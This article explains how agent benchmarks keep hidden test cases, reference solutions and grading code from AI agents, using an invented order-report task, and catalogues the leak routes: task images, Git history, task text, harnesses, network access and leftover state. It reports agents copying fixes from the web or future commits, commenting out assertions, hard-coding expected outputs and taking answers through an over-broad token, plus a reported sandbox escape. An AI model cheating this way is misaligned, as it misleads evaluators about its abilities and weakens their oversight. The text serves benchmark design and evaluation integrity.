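# Keeping hidden test cases and private project files out of an AI agent's reach

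## What does an agent benchmark have to hide, and from whom?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI agent works. An agent is an AI model that works in many steps, using tools to open files, run shell commands, edit code and sometimes browse the web, and looking at each result before it goes on. In older tests of language models, a model answered a question and a program compared the answer with a key that the model couldn't open. An agent often can open the file containing the key, so whoever builds an agent benchmark has to decide what the agent may reach.

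Most such evaluations have the same parts. A task statement describes what the agent should do. The harness is the software that starts the agent, assembles its prompts, gives it tools and records what it does. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "agent harness", which lets a model act, from an "evaluation harness", which runs the tasks and grades them.) The agent works in a workspace, usually a directory inside a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and programs. After the agent stops, a program called the evaluator runs or inspects its work and scores it.

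A task usually also has a reference solution, which is the benchmark author's own correct answer. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the grading works. But this means that a complete answer is stored on a disk somewhere, often close to the task itself. Harbor is a framework for running agent tasks, and its *Overview* describes each task as a single directory that holds an instruction, an environment, a `solution` folder and a `tests` folder. The agent needs the instruction and the environment, but should not have access to the other two folders.

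In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) rest the case for secrecy entirely on the condition that a score supports a claim about a capability only as long as success requires that capability. An agent that copies the answers out of a folder has shown that it can find them, but not that it can solve the tasks.

A private project root is the top directory of a project tree that only the benchmark's operator can read. It holds the hidden cases, expected outputs, reference solution and private evaluation files. A hidden workload case is one concrete input, with its size and settings, that the agent never sees while working. The evaluator runs the agent's work on this input to score it.

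"Hidden test cases" and "private project files" are descriptions, as the literature has no settled term for either. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) uses "hidden data" for expected answers and held-out test inputs. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the inputs private. The meaning of "workload" also varies. In *BOXBOX* (2026), a benchmark of 100 speed-up tasks, it is the fixed job on which the evaluator times a project, such as compiling the database SQLite when the project is a compiler. In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), it is a whole family of tasks with its environment and evaluator. Directory layouts are more consistent than the vocabulary. Each task pack in *Relic* (2026), for instance, has separate folders for hidden tests, public issues, held-out issues and a reference repository.

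### An invented example: the order-report tool

The following task is invented. A shop has a small program that reads a file of orders and writes a report of monthly sales. The program has two faults. It counts an order twice when the same order number appears on two rows, and it is slow on large files. The agent must correct it and speed it up. The agent gets this directory:

```
order-report/                  visible root
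├── README.md                  what the tool must do
├── src/
│   ├── main.py
│   ├── read_orders.py
│   └── monthly_totals.py
└── samples/
    ├── small_shop.csv         300 rows
    ├── refunds.csv
    └── two_currencies.csv
```

The operator keeps another one:

```
order-report-private/          private project root
├── cases/                     40 hidden workload cases
│   ├── case_01/
│   ├── ...
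│   └── case_40/
├── expected/                  the correct report for each case
│   ├── case_01.json
│   ├── ...
│   └── case_40.json
├── reference/                 the author's corrected, fast tool
└── evaluator/
    ├── run_case.py            starts the tool on one case
    └── compare.py             checks the report and the time
```

One of the forty cases looks like this:

```
case_17
  input      orders.csv, 2,000,000 rows; 60,000 of them repeat
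             an earlier order number
  settings   one report line per month; at most 1 GB of memory
  expected   12 monthly totals, each order counted once
```

The README states that when a number is repeated, only the last row counts. Case 17 tests the same rule on a much larger input. If the agent repairs the double counting by comparing each row with every earlier row, *n* rows take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 44,850 for the 300-row sample and about two trillion for case 17. An agent that had tried its repair only on the sample would notice nothing wrong.

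We can score the example using the rule from Liu and colleagues. If the original program runs in time *B* and the agent's version runs in time *T*, a correct result earns 1 − *T*/*B*, or zero if the new version is no faster. An incorrect result earns zero. If the original tool takes 100 seconds on case 17, a correct version that takes 50 seconds earns 0.5.

Real benchmarks come close to this arrangement. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a problem description, a correct but slow codebase and an empty folder for its edits. It withholds the reference implementation, the validation inputs and the speedup the agent has to reach. In Accelerate Bench, the agent can run a public test as often as it likes, typically on two inputs. A separate verifier then scores the final program on private inputs, typically four. For an airflow simulation, the private inputs include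 speeds and wing angles that the public test doesn't use.

The secret can be a seed, the starting number of a random generator, instead of a stored file. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) describes an evaluator that generates its test inputs from secret seeds. It uses one seed for the feedback that the agent may request and another for the final evaluation, and the two sets of inputs do not overlap. The benchmark's operator has to guard the seeds as carefully as a folder of test cases.

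### Three classes of material

Houlamy and colleagues designed the SplitBench framework to keep the agent, the test run and the answers apart. They sort everything in a task into three classes: material that is public, material that belongs only in the environment where the tests run, and material that never leaves the operator's side.

In the order-report task, the visible root is public. The program `run_case.py` needs to be present only during the tests, when the evaluator starts the agent's tool. Terminal-Bench's *task overview* describes similar timing for a well-known benchmark of command-line tasks, where the software copies the test files into the container after the agent has run. The expected reports and the reference solution are never released. `compare.py` can stay with them because the agent's tool runs without it.

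Case inputs must be hidden from the agent but not from the program it writes. All forty stay in the private root while the agent works. When case 17 is timed, the agent's tool must read that case's two million rows. The agent has stopped by then, but its code is running and can do anything the agent wrote it to do, so the expected report must be hidden from both the agent and its program. If an operator copied the whole of `order-report-private/` into the test container for convenience, the submitted tool could open `case_17.json` and print it.

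Some evaluations hide material from task writers and model developers as well as from agents and their programs. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks in which reference solutions, labels and grading scripts are hidden from both the agent's workspace and the person or program that writes the instructions. This makes sense because a writer who has seen the solution can let a hint slip into the task statement. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has announced a testing programme that runs volunteered models on blind data in a sequestered environment, so that the test data do not end up in any developer's training set.

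The operator hides the test cases but publishes the rules they test. Anthropic says that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, and the Sage report describes checking every grading criterion against the public prompt for thresholds that the prompt never stated. If the README left out the rule for repeated order numbers and case 17 tested it anyway, an agent could fail through no fault of its own.

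### What each hidden item gives away

Even without the answer, a test input allows special-casing, which means writing a program that works on the known inputs and no others. Suppose the agent saw the file for case 17 and noticed that every repeated order number stood directly below its first occurrence. It could then compare each row only with the one above and skip the general search. The tool would be fast and correct on case 17 but wrong for any shop whose duplicates are further apart.

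Knowing an input helps the agent even more in a speed task. During its working time, the agent can run a slow, correct version of the tool on that input and store the report, then submit a tool that recognises the file and prints the stored text. If that takes a tenth of a second, the case scores 0.999, compared with 0.5 for honestly doubling the speed. The agent doesn't need to open the folder of expected outputs, because it can generate the answer from the leaked input.

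Some benchmarks show their inputs, and there is an argument for doing so. Engineers tune real programs to the data those programs run on, and Cui and colleagues concede that specialising for a fixed workload can be sound engineering. They conclude that benchmark designers have to decide whether to measure performance on one concrete workload or general ability across a family of them. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) finds that current benchmarks often expose the workload, the stress test or the region of code to optimise, and recommends validation on workloads that the agent cannot fully see while it searches for a patch. The order-report task is meant to measure whether an agent can repair the tool for any order file, so its forty inputs have to stay private.

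An agent that can see a test's expected outputs can simply copy them. Houlamy and colleagues give a real example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The agent must extend a scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" yields "ace". If it reads "ace" in the tests, it can write that value into the interpreter without building the feature. An agent can also copy answers from a hidden file if they are public elsewhere. *COLLIDER-BENCH* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to reproduce published analyses from the Large Hadron Collider. The benchmark withholds the reference values during the run, but some of those values appear in the papers that the agent has to read. A second AI model therefore inspects the workspace to check whether the submitted numbers came from a real simulation.

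The reference solution reveals the method, so it helps an agent on every case. An agent that copied `reference/` in the order-report task would have a working tool that passed all forty cases and any replacements for them, so new cases cannot expose the copying. A target speedup is less important to hide, though an agent that knows the target can stop working as soon as it reaches it.

An agent that reads the evaluator's code can learn what it checks and what it leaves unchecked. If `compare.py` checked the twelve monthly totals but ignored the customer names elsewhere in the report, an agent that had read it could drop the names to save time. Cui and colleagues observed a similar case, in which an agent left the final validation code alone but studied how the validator exercised the program, inferred the structure of the test, and reshaped the source code to fit. The program became very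 fast on the measured path but not faster in general.

Benchmark designers disagree about whether this code has to be secret. BOXBOX and Collider-Bench both keep it from the agent. Houlamy and colleagues allow it to be public as long as it doesn't contain the expected answers. They assume that an agent may know how its work will be graded, since published grading code can turn up in training data or on a website. That assumption is the safer one to design around. Hiding `compare.py` takes the operator little effort and makes gaps in the checks harder to find, but it doesn't fix them.

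### Leaks and their neighbours

A leak is any path by which material meant to stay hidden becomes visible to the agent, whether or not the agent uses it. Such paths include files, prompts, version history, tools, the network, feedback from the evaluator and traces of earlier runs. But as Shao and colleagues point out, an exposed file does not invalidate a run in which the agent never used it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has the most careful vocabulary for describing the use of a leak. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as a model's exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST's *Background* adds that what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, so a model can cheat without knowing that it is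 breaking a rule. An agent that happened to see `case_17.json` in a directory listing and used it would spoil the score as much as one that went looking for it.

CAISI divides cheating into two categories. One is solution contamination, in which the model gets access to information that improperly reveals the solution. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* reports that agents working on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent must recover a secret string, found one such string in a configuration file left within their reach. NIST judges cheating against the realistic setting that the task imitates. A programmer who speeds up the order-report tool at work may read the manual of a file-reading library, so an agent may too. That programmer would not have the finished reports for next month's files, so the agent should not have them either.

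Training-data contamination occurs before the run, when the benchmark's material enters the data used to train the model, which can later reproduce it. If the author of the order-report task had put the expected reports on a public website last year, a model might reproduce them even if the private root were sealed. Conversely, NIST notes that solution contamination can affect a benchmark newer than the model, which the training data cannot have contained. File permissions on the private root help against leaks during the run but have no effect on what the model learned in training.

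Grader gaming, CAISI's other category, doesn't require the model to have any hidden information. The model exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task. In one of NIST's examples, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false). The model commented out the assertion so that it no longer ran, and the tests passed.

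Weak tests are a fault in the benchmark and can mislead even when the agent doesn't cheat. If none of the forty cases contained a repeated order number, a tool that still counted orders twice would pass them all, and the agent might sincerely report that the work was done. An agent can also exploit such a fault on purpose. Houlamy and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task that asks for the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a dataset. The test only checked whether the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, and one attacking agent submitted a file containing every number below ten million. This would count as grader gaming under CAISI's definition. Houlamy and colleagues classify it as a weak test, which is the task author's responsibility to fix. Separating directories would not have prevented it.

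Hard-coding, where an agent writes the values that a test checks directly into its program, is also a borderline case. NIST lists it under grader gaming, but if the agent got the values from the private root, there is also a leak that the operator has to close. If they came from one of the three sample files, nothing leaked, and the benchmark lacks a case that differs from the samples.

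## How does hidden material reach the agent?

In the order-report task, the operator copies the visible root into the agent's container and keeps the private root elsewhere. The container also holds an operating system, installed programs and perhaps the project's history, and the agent receives prompts, tools and often a network connection. Hidden material can still reach the agent through any of these.

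Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it. In each task, an agent must fix a bug that the developers of a public software project have already fixed, starting from the code as it was before their fix. The agent succeeds if its code passes the tests from the original fix. The reference solution is the developers' own change, which anyone can usually read on GitHub, where many such projects keep their code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks that often require changes to several files.

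### Files left in the task image

A container starts from an image, a stored file system with the necessary programs installed. The task's author writes a build recipe for the image. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) warns that the agent can generally read whatever the recipe generates or copies in. If the recipe for the order-report task copied in the private root along with the visible one, every agent could read all forty expected reports from the start.

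Terminal-Bench copies the tests in after the agent has run. This is safer than putting them in the image and locking them with file permissions, because the benchmark allows agents to work with full administrator rights, which let them open any file that is present. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for the benchmark, prefers to grant those rights, arguing that struggling with permissions makes a task harder in an uninteresting way.

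Copying the tests in late doesn't protect answers stored elsewhere, such as the Cybench string in the configuration file. Someone had included it by accident, and CAISI learned of the leak only because agents had found it. Whoever writes such a task has to remove the string from the file and search the rest of the image for other copies, including in files unrelated to testing.

Sometimes much more is left behind, as in a SWE-bench Pro task taken from Ansible, a tool for administering servers. Shao and colleagues found that the agent could read both the project's repaired code and the hidden tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the whole benchmark that began with repairs to 40 container images, some of which contained leaked test files and the sample data that the tests read.

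An author can also delete the answer from one place and miss a duplicate, since building or installing a program often creates a second copy of its code. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, describes a model that copied code from a folder of build output instead of writing it as the task required. On FeatureBench, another coding benchmark, a model found the target code in a parallel source directory and then only had to fix the import errors. The researchers removed the build output, the installed copies of the target projects and the parallel directories.

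*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a longer list of removals that also includes caches, credentials and stray patch files, which record the lines a change adds and deletes. For FeatureBench, the experimenters deleted the hidden tests and their bytecode, the compiled form that Python saves next to a program. Bytecode is hard for people to read, but it still contains the expected values, and deleting only the readable file may leave it behind.

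An installed program can also reveal that a bug has been fixed. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already on the system, but the system image dated from after the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that a fix existed, which drew it towards searching for that fix instead of working one out. Installing the version of jq current at the time of the bug report would have removed this clue.

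### Version history

Most software projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores a snapshot of the whole project each time a developer records a change. Each snapshot is a commit and points back to the one before it. Suppose that the order-report tool came from a real project, whose developers repaired the double counting in their fourth commit:

```
commit 1 ── commit 2 ── commit 3 ── commit 4
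                           │           │
                           │           └─ the developers' repair
                           └─ the agent starts here
```

The benchmark's author copies the project and sets it back to commit 3. The files in the folder contain the fault again, but commit 4 is still in Git's database. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains why. Git finds commits by following references, which are named pointers such as branches and tags. When an author returns to an older commit or deletes a branch, Git changes the references but not the commits. A commit that no reference leads to is "unreachable", but it stays in the database until Git's garbage collection deletes it. Garbage collection keeps anything that still appears in the reflog, a log of where each reference used to point, and by default it also keeps recent objects.

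So the author has to remove commit 4 itself as well as everything that leads to it. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes a clean-up that covers all of the following:

| What to remove | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Remotes | The address of the original project, and Git's local record of its branches |
| Other branches and tags | Named paths to commits after the starting point |
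| Reflogs | Earlier positions of the references, including those from before the author set the project back |
| Temporary pointers | The position before the last reset, and the result of the last download |
| Unreachable objects | Later commits that have lost their names but are still stored |

In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified reported that agents were reading future commits. The benchmark's maintainers already had code meant to hide the later history and had believed it was sufficient. CAISI then searched its own records and found some runs in which Anthropic's Opus 4 had viewed future commits, but none in which it had read the solution to its task. In one run, Opus 4 searched the history for a string connected with the tests for its bug and found a later commit that changed the test logic.

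The maintainers have since removed the future history from their images, and they did more clean-up in early 2026. But repairing a benchmark doesn't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Jain, who works at Cursor, the company behind a code editor, notes that the images Cursor was using predated the repair.

SWE-bench Pro had the same fault. A user reported it in 2025, and the following May Poolside, a company that trains coding models, ran into it too. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report that the score of Laguna M.1, a model in training, "leapt 20%" over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it ahead of much larger and more mature models. Its results on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the team suspected a shortcut and found that the task images contained the unpruned history. In one run on an Ansible task, the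 agent searched the history for a function's name, found the commit with the fix and read it in full. Poolside was training the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a leak in a training task can teach a model to look for leaks.

Adams and colleagues then checked related benchmarks and found that several had been only partly cleaned up. SWE-bench Multilingual removed the other branches but kept tags that could lead to the solution. SWE-PolyBench's published images had been cleaned, but the code that builds them had not, so building new images brought the leak back. Multi-SWE-bench also had the fault.

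*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) proposes a short clean-up for SWE-bench Pro that removes the remotes and references and creates a single branch at the starting commit. If Gui's account of Git is right, the clean-up would also need to delete the unreachable commits, because an agent can read Git's database without using a reference.

Experimenters disagree about whether to keep the history from before the starting point. *BeyondSWE* (2026) keeps it because a developer could realistically inspect it, and Rajendhran keeps it too. Jain's team deletes the whole Git directory, starts a new one with a single commit, and restores the original only for scoring. *Same Model, Different Harness* also uses a single artificial commit on SWE-bench Verified. A single commit is easier to get right, since the author doesn't have to find every path to the later commits, but it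 removes material that engineers use, such as the record of when and why somebody changed a line. That would be a minor loss for a small project like the order-report tool, but pruning only the later commits is worth the extra work for an old project whose past decisions help explain a bug.

Agents may keep searching for the answer even after it has been removed from the Git history. Gui gave models 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, three times each, after pruning the history and blocking the network. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, typically after an honest effort had stalled. Models looked first for later branches, then in Git's internal storage, and finally across the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui chose tasks difficult enough to provoke such attempts, so the experiment doesn't measure how common they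 are in ordinary use.

It does give operators a reason not to rely on an answer being hard to find. An agent can also find it without looking for it. Gui counts a routine look through the full history as honest work, even if it displays a later commit, but an agent that saw the repair this way would still get a score it hadn't earned.

### The task statement

A task's instructions can give away the answer even when every file is hidden correctly. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 tasks from the original SWE-bench that SWE-agent, an early coding agent, had passed using GPT-4. In 82 of them, or about 33%, the bug report or the comments below it spelled out the solution, and the model could receive both as input. One report, from the algebra library SymPy, contained the exact code needed.

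The share was just as high on SWE-bench Verified, at 37 of the 112 passes. Screening tasks for clear descriptions would not have removed reports that include the solution, because those reports are very clear.

*SWE-Bench+* is better known for a much larger claim, that removing suspicious passes cut the agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the lower figure as 5.49%.) The removed passes include some that Aleithan and colleagues attribute to weak tests, so the drop does not measure the effect of leaked solutions alone.

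Whether a suggested repair in a bug report is a leak depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. In real bug reports, the user may suggest a repair, and a programmer would be foolish to ignore it. By CAISI's realistic-setting standard, an agent may use the suggestion too. But if the benchmark is meant to test whether agents can diagnose bugs, its author should remove the suggestion.

The people who wrote the specification for each SWE-bench Pro task sometimes included hidden material. Dan and colleagues found 22 specifications that gave away details of the solution or the tests. Some described the reference solution file by file, and others copied expected values from the tests. One, for the email service Tutanota, named the error-handling block the agent should change and the function containing it. The revised specification states only which error must reach which part of the program.

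The engineers who revised these tasks required the instructions to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution produces it. In the order-report task, "when a number is repeated, only the last row counts" states a behaviour, whereas "keep a table of order numbers and overwrite the earlier entry" would reveal the method that produces most of the speed-up.

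A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a program from the edited text alone. The team kept the edit only if that program passed the hidden tests. They discarded some tasks because the tests checked an incidental detail of how the developers had written their code. Correct programs would have failed those tests unless the task text stated the detail, which would have revealed the solution.

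It can be hard to tell whether an instruction states a necessary requirement or gives away the solution. An AI model and a human auditor flagged suspicious tasks, and engineers then reviewed every flag. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks. The most common type of rejected flag, with 26 cases, claimed that the instructions leaked the solution.

### The harness

An agent can also receive hidden material without looking for it, because the harness controls what goes into the prompt and which folders the agent can open. In its audit *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, the research group DebugML found thousands of instances of cheating across more than 28 benchmark submissions, as Rajendhran reports. The group searched the run records with a method called Meerkat. Three of the audit's cases involve the harness.

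Pilot, a harness for Terminal-Bench, exposed the tests directory to the agent. Copying the tests into the agent's environment late does not keep them hidden if the harness supplies them from another source. An operator who accepts outside harnesses therefore has to control which folders each one can open, and should keep the tests on a machine the harness cannot reach until the agent has stopped.

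ForgeCode, also on Terminal-Bench, loaded AGENTS.md files, which coding agents commonly read for standing advice about a project, such as how to build it or which style to follow. Some of the files it loaded contained answers to the tasks. Its reported score was 81.8%, and replacing the affected runs lowers it to about 71.7%. The operator can prevent such leaks by treating these files as part of the submission, reading them before the run, and refusing any that contain advice about a particular task.

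Some harnesses search a collection for material related to a problem and add it to the model's prompt. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) includes a benchmark of programming problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), and a harness used on it retrieved the actual test problems together with their solutions. To prevent this, the operator has to remove every test problem, including reworded copies, from the collection before the harness searches it.

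In any of these cases, the agent may have only used the material it was given, so checking its actions for suspicious searches might find nothing. The operator also has to save and inspect the complete prompt and a list of the folders the harness made available.

File paths can give the agent hints. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) notes that harnesses put the working directory into the prompt. One test checked whether agents would choose Microsoft's Azure cloud service when the task didn't name a provider. The test ran under a user account named "azureuser", so "azure" appeared in every file path. The agent picked Azure, and the testers couldn't tell whether it would have done so without the hint. In the order-report task, a folder named `keep-last-duplicate-sorted` would hint at both the rule and a pattern in the data. Microsoft recommends neutral paths such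 as `/workspace/project`.

A harness can also supply credentials that give an agent more access than the operator intended. *SlackBench* (2026) is a benchmark of collaborative work that uses code repositories and messages from the workplace chat program Slack. During its development, the researchers gave agents a private GitHub token, a kind of password for programs. The token also gave them access to the repository containing all the benchmark's questions and reference answers. In a few runs, the agent went directly to that repository and took the answers.

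The researchers have decided not to publish all the reference answers and will provide them to other researchers on request. That makes the answers harder to find on the public web, but it wouldn't have stopped this leak, because the token gave access to the private copy. A token limited to the repositories needed for the task would have stopped it.

### The network

An agent with internet access can look for the repaired version of a project. CAISI used to run SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the software their tasks required. In two tasks, OpenAI's o3 found and read a newer version of the code it was meant to repair. Besides looking on GitHub, o3 used Python's package installer to download the latest release of a library and read its source. On Cybench, CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 solved an exercise using an answer or walkthrough from the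 web, and one in which o3 did. People had published these walkthroughs after the original hacking competitions.

Newer models appear to do this much more often. Jain used an AI auditor to examine 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max. In 57% of them, the model found the original repair or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the repair from the Git history. These figures are not directly comparable with CAISI's, because CAISI used different tasks and a different detection tool. They also depend on the instructions, since Jain saw more attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Still, they suggest that the web was a far more important route than the Git history for this model.

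The benchmark itself may be online as well. One of Jain's agents found a copy of SWE-bench on another website that showed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another agent obtained hidden test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its program.

Adams and colleagues tried blocking GitHub at Poolside. This was awkward because the software that prepared and scored the tasks needed GitHub to install other programs, and agents had legitimate reasons to visit the site, such as reading the source code of a library that the project used. The block worked well against direct searches for SWE-bench repairs, but agents then searched web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. Some of these attempts failed, but popular software is copied in so many places that no operator could list them all.

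Benchmarks that aren't built from public repairs can also have this problem. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks the agent to identify a player's moves from a video of the text adventure Zork. Adams and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for the same sequence of moves. The task requires a download from YouTube, so the operator can't simply cut off the agent's internet access.

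In another Terminal-Bench task, an agent working on a graphics program found a small published program that had inspired the task but did not solve it. Adams and colleagues are reluctant to call this cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is part of a programmer's skill.

They conclude that benchmark design alone cannot fix these leaks as long as the agent has network access. That seems right for tasks that need the open web, but many repair tasks need it only to install software, which the operator can do before the agent starts. Dan and colleagues therefore allow the container to contact only the service that runs the AI model. They introduced a network block after a leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. So it could have solved many of these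 tasks without copying, but no one could tell which from the original score.

A firewall around the container may not be enough, because some harnesses offer a web search that runs on another computer. The query and results pass through the agent's conversation with the model service, so the container never contacts a website. Dan and colleagues switch such tools off. With the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Anthropic's Opus 5 contacted sites that host code, and 25 of those runs downloaded the task's own project.

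Jain's team uses a looser arrangement that blocks everything except a list of package registries, so agents can still install software. Together with a clean history, this lowered the SWE-bench Pro score of Cursor's own model by about 21 points. But a registry also distributes newer versions of the project under test, which is how o3 obtained repaired code at CAISI. An operator who allows registries should restrict which versions an agent can download, or serve a fixed set of packages from a local copy.

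A narrower block can sometimes be enough. Rajendhran's company, Superconductor, tests agents on changes from its own codebase. In an audit of 339 runs, it found that agents had retrieved the original solution in 49, using GitHub's tools or search in 12 of those. The company pruned the Git history and blocked GitHub's website, file servers and storage, but left the rest of the network open. When it ran the tests again, it found no sign of the later commits in the work logs. The evidence is the company's own account of a test on ten code changes. The block probably worked because the solutions, unlike those for a popular public project, were online only on GitHub.

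Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the task prompt that forbade copying solutions from the web or from other parts of the Git history. In early tests, this reduced copying by a model that was particularly prone to it, but did not eliminate it. The instruction also makes the rules clear, so an operator can more fairly penalise an agent that breaks them.

Technical isolation can also fail. Rajendhran notes that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

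### Residue and shared services

Material can pass from one run to another if the operator doesn't clear everything away between them. Suppose the operator of the order-report task runs the reference solution in a container to check that the task works, then starts an agent in the same container. The forty finished reports may still be in a temporary folder. Similarly, a second agent could find the program that the first one wrote.

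Gui's agents searched temporary folders for leftover tests and answers. They also looked for the original project folder, because a Git copy records where it came from. Gui had already deleted that folder, so they found nothing.

The usual remedy is to start each run from a clean copy. *RRSI* (2026), which compares different harnesses, describes destroying and rebuilding the Terminal-Bench containers between the arms of a comparison. *Same Model, Different Harness* starts both sides from separate copies of the same prepared project. Otherwise, the second harness might score higher simply because it ran second.

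Leftover state from the agent's work can also carry over into the scoring of the same run. To prevent this, *BeyondSWE* extracts the agent's changes and applies them to a new container, as do Dan and colleagues. Houlamy and colleagues go further and start a new environment for every test case.

Leftover files can also hurt the agent. Dan and colleagues found that when an agent temporarily set its changes aside and then restored them, old compiled files could remain in the project. The evaluator then loaded the original, unrepaired code, so it could fail a correct solution. The team now deletes those files before testing.

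The evaluator may retain information that the agent can exploit. Shao and colleagues report that state left over in the evaluator created a loophole in CoreWars, a Terminal-Bench task. They also describe a speed test that ran each program once as a warm-up and then timed it on the same inputs. The agent's program saved its answers during the warm-up, so in the timed run it only had to look them up, which took about 0.009 milliseconds.

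The same thing could happen with case 17 of the order-report task, where a warm-up on the hidden input would let the tool save the finished report. The operator could warm up the tool on a different file of the same size or, before the timed run, restart it and delete everything it has written.

Material can pass from one run to the next through services outside the container, because rebuilding the container does not clear them. Several runs may share a package cache, a database or a storage account, and an agent that can write to one may leave material there for the next agent to read. Some harnesses also keep a memory of earlier sessions, which can carry a solution into a new run even when the container is clean. Published cases of such leaks through a shared service are rare, but the operator can guard against them by giving each run its own copy of the service with an empty memory, or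 by making the shared copy read-only. An agent that is allowed to submit its work repeatedly can also learn about hidden cases from its scores.

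## How much does a leak change a score?

A leak can account for most of a score or make no difference to it. The case for distrusting the score, before anyone knows which, has three premises:

1. A score supports a claim about a capability only if success on the tasks required that capability.
2. An agent that can find an answer and submit it in working form succeeds without the capability.
3. The benchmark left such an answer where the agent could reach it.

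Therefore success did not require the capability, and the score alone does not support the claim.

Shao and colleagues call the condition in the first premise "protocol validity". The second premise holds only if the agent can use the leak. An agent may find a compiled test file but fail to read the expected values in it, or find a later commit that concerns a different bug. The operator can check the third premise for each task.

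An agent with access to leaked files may still have the capability being tested, and its score may be accurate. For example, it might repair the order-report tool without using `reference/`, even though it could read that folder. But readers couldn't tell from the score alone whether the agent had done the work itself or copied from the folder. They would need a record of the run, or a second run with the folder removed.

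### From an exposed file to a misleading score

Shao and colleagues divide the failure into three steps: expose, exploit and mislead. In the order-report task, the operator exposes `case_17.json` by leaving it in the agent's container. The agent exploits it by building the stored totals into its tool. The score misleads once the evaluator gives credit for those totals and the operator reports the result as evidence of programming skill.

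A leak does not always raise an agent's score. The agent may see the private folder in a directory listing and open nothing in it, or it may copy the totals for the wrong test case and score zero. The operator still has to close the leak, because the next agent may gain from it.

An agent that reads the expected report and then submits a general repair is harder to judge. Shao and colleagues count a run as misleading only if the exposed material affected the submission and the evaluator gave credit for the result. But an agent that has seen the correct totals can check its repair against them, which can help it without leaving a trace in the code.

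The second step doesn't require bad intent. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing a security fault in bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The experimenters had deliberately kept the project's full history, and the agent looked there for the original fix. A developer investigating the same fault would have done the same. The paper blames the benchmark, whose workspace contained the answer.

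### Measuring the difference

Shao and colleagues measure the inflation with the Mislead gap:

*G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>

Here *S*<sub>exploit</sub> is the score with the shortcut and *S*<sub>intended</sub> is the score on the same task without it. In the earlier example, an agent that stored the report for case 17 scored 0.999, while one that honestly doubled the tool's speed scored 0.5. If the first agent would also have scored 0.5 with the leak closed, its Mislead gap is 0.499.

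The hard part is finding *S*<sub>intended</sub>. The most direct method is a paired rerun, which means running the same agent on the same tasks once with the leak open and once with it closed. Shao and colleagues also accept a defensible baseline from honest runs. Without any comparison, an auditor can show that an agent used a leak but not how much it gained. In five cases with such a comparison, Shao and colleagues found gaps of 0.45 to 1.00, but the group is too small and selective to show what is typical.

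Counting every suspicious pass as a failure can't replace a rerun, because it is likely to underestimate *S*<sub>intended</sub>. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that forbids two common commands for reading Git history. Where the experimenters can't disable the commands, they mark any successful run that used one as failed. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also removes passes that the agent would have earned without the command.

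### A simple model of inflation

Suppose an agent passes a share *p* of tasks without help. A share *e* of the tasks has a leak, and the agent successfully uses the leak in a share *u* of those. It then passes all of the *e*·*u* tasks where it used a leak, and a share *p* of the rest:

observed score = *e*·*u* + (1 − *e*·*u*)·*p* = *p* + *e*·*u*·(1 − *p*)

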